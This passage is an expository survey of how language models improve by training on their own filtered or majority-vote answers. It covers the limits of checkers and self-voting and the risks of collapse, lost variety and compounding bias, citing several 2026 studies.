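If the next model reproduces this mixture and the checker works equally well on its answers, 97% of the next accepted set will be right. If a checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share of right answers doesn't change. The checker doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. A test suite can reject a faulty program without containing a correct one, and a person may recognise a good answer without being able to write it.

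Several methods repeat this cycle. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes STaR, which generates solutions, filters them and fine-tunes the model on what remains. V-STaR also uses the wrong solutions to train a better checker.

Selection can't find a right answer that the model never writes, and it accepts programs whose faults the tests don't cover. It can also reduce variety. A model that solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10% produces nine times as many accepted answers to the easier one, so hard problems become rarer in the data unless the developer corrects the balance.

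A checker's biases also compound. If it accepts formal answers twice as often as equally good informal ones, the odds of a formal answer double each round. If the answers start evenly split, 97% of accepted answers are formal after five rounds.

### Models that select their own answers

Many recent methods use no outside checker. In a common one, the model answers each question several times and is rewarded for the most frequent answer. This can improve accuracy because a model may give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, even if it doesn't always give it.

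The improvement has a limit. Suppose the right answer is the most common one on 60% of problems, where it appears in half of the attempts. On the other 40%, it appears in a fifth of the attempts and some wrong answer is more common. Average accuracy is 38%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, but the model now never solves the other problems. Before training, 16 attempts at one of them would have included a right answer 97% of the time.

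In work by Shafayat and colleagues, described in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), training on majority answers brought gains at first, but longer runs collapsed. Keeping only questions that the model answered consistently delayed the collapse. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still disagree about when training without labels works. The paper examines whether the errors in the votes across a whole batch of questions have anything in common. Errors with nothing in common may largely cancel out, as random errors did in weak-to-strong training.

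Other results are more encouraging. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learned from a teacher that was given the model's own majority answer. On harder tests and tests from other subjects, this worked as well as training with correct answers. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave a model only broad descriptions of topics, and the model taught itself using questions and worked answers it had written. It improved in several subjects and kept its abilities in others. Sick and colleagues attribute the gains to abilities the model already had, which suggests a limit similar to the one for majority votes.

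Rewarding a model for confidence is riskier because an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors, as *DE-Venus* (2026) notes. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) cites evidence that rewarding a model for certainty can also make its answers less varied.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys models that judge their own answers and finds that many still depend on human input, through initial supervised training, prompts written by people or human rules for judging. Good results with such methods therefore don't show that a model could keep improving without outside information.

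Checking one update may not be enough either. *Third Eye* (2026) tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters right after a verified self-update and again after one more. The second update could make performance substantially worse even when the first had seemed harmless. This was partly because the researchers had chosen the first update from several candidates, which made it look better than it was. Each update used only two examples, so larger batches might be more stable.
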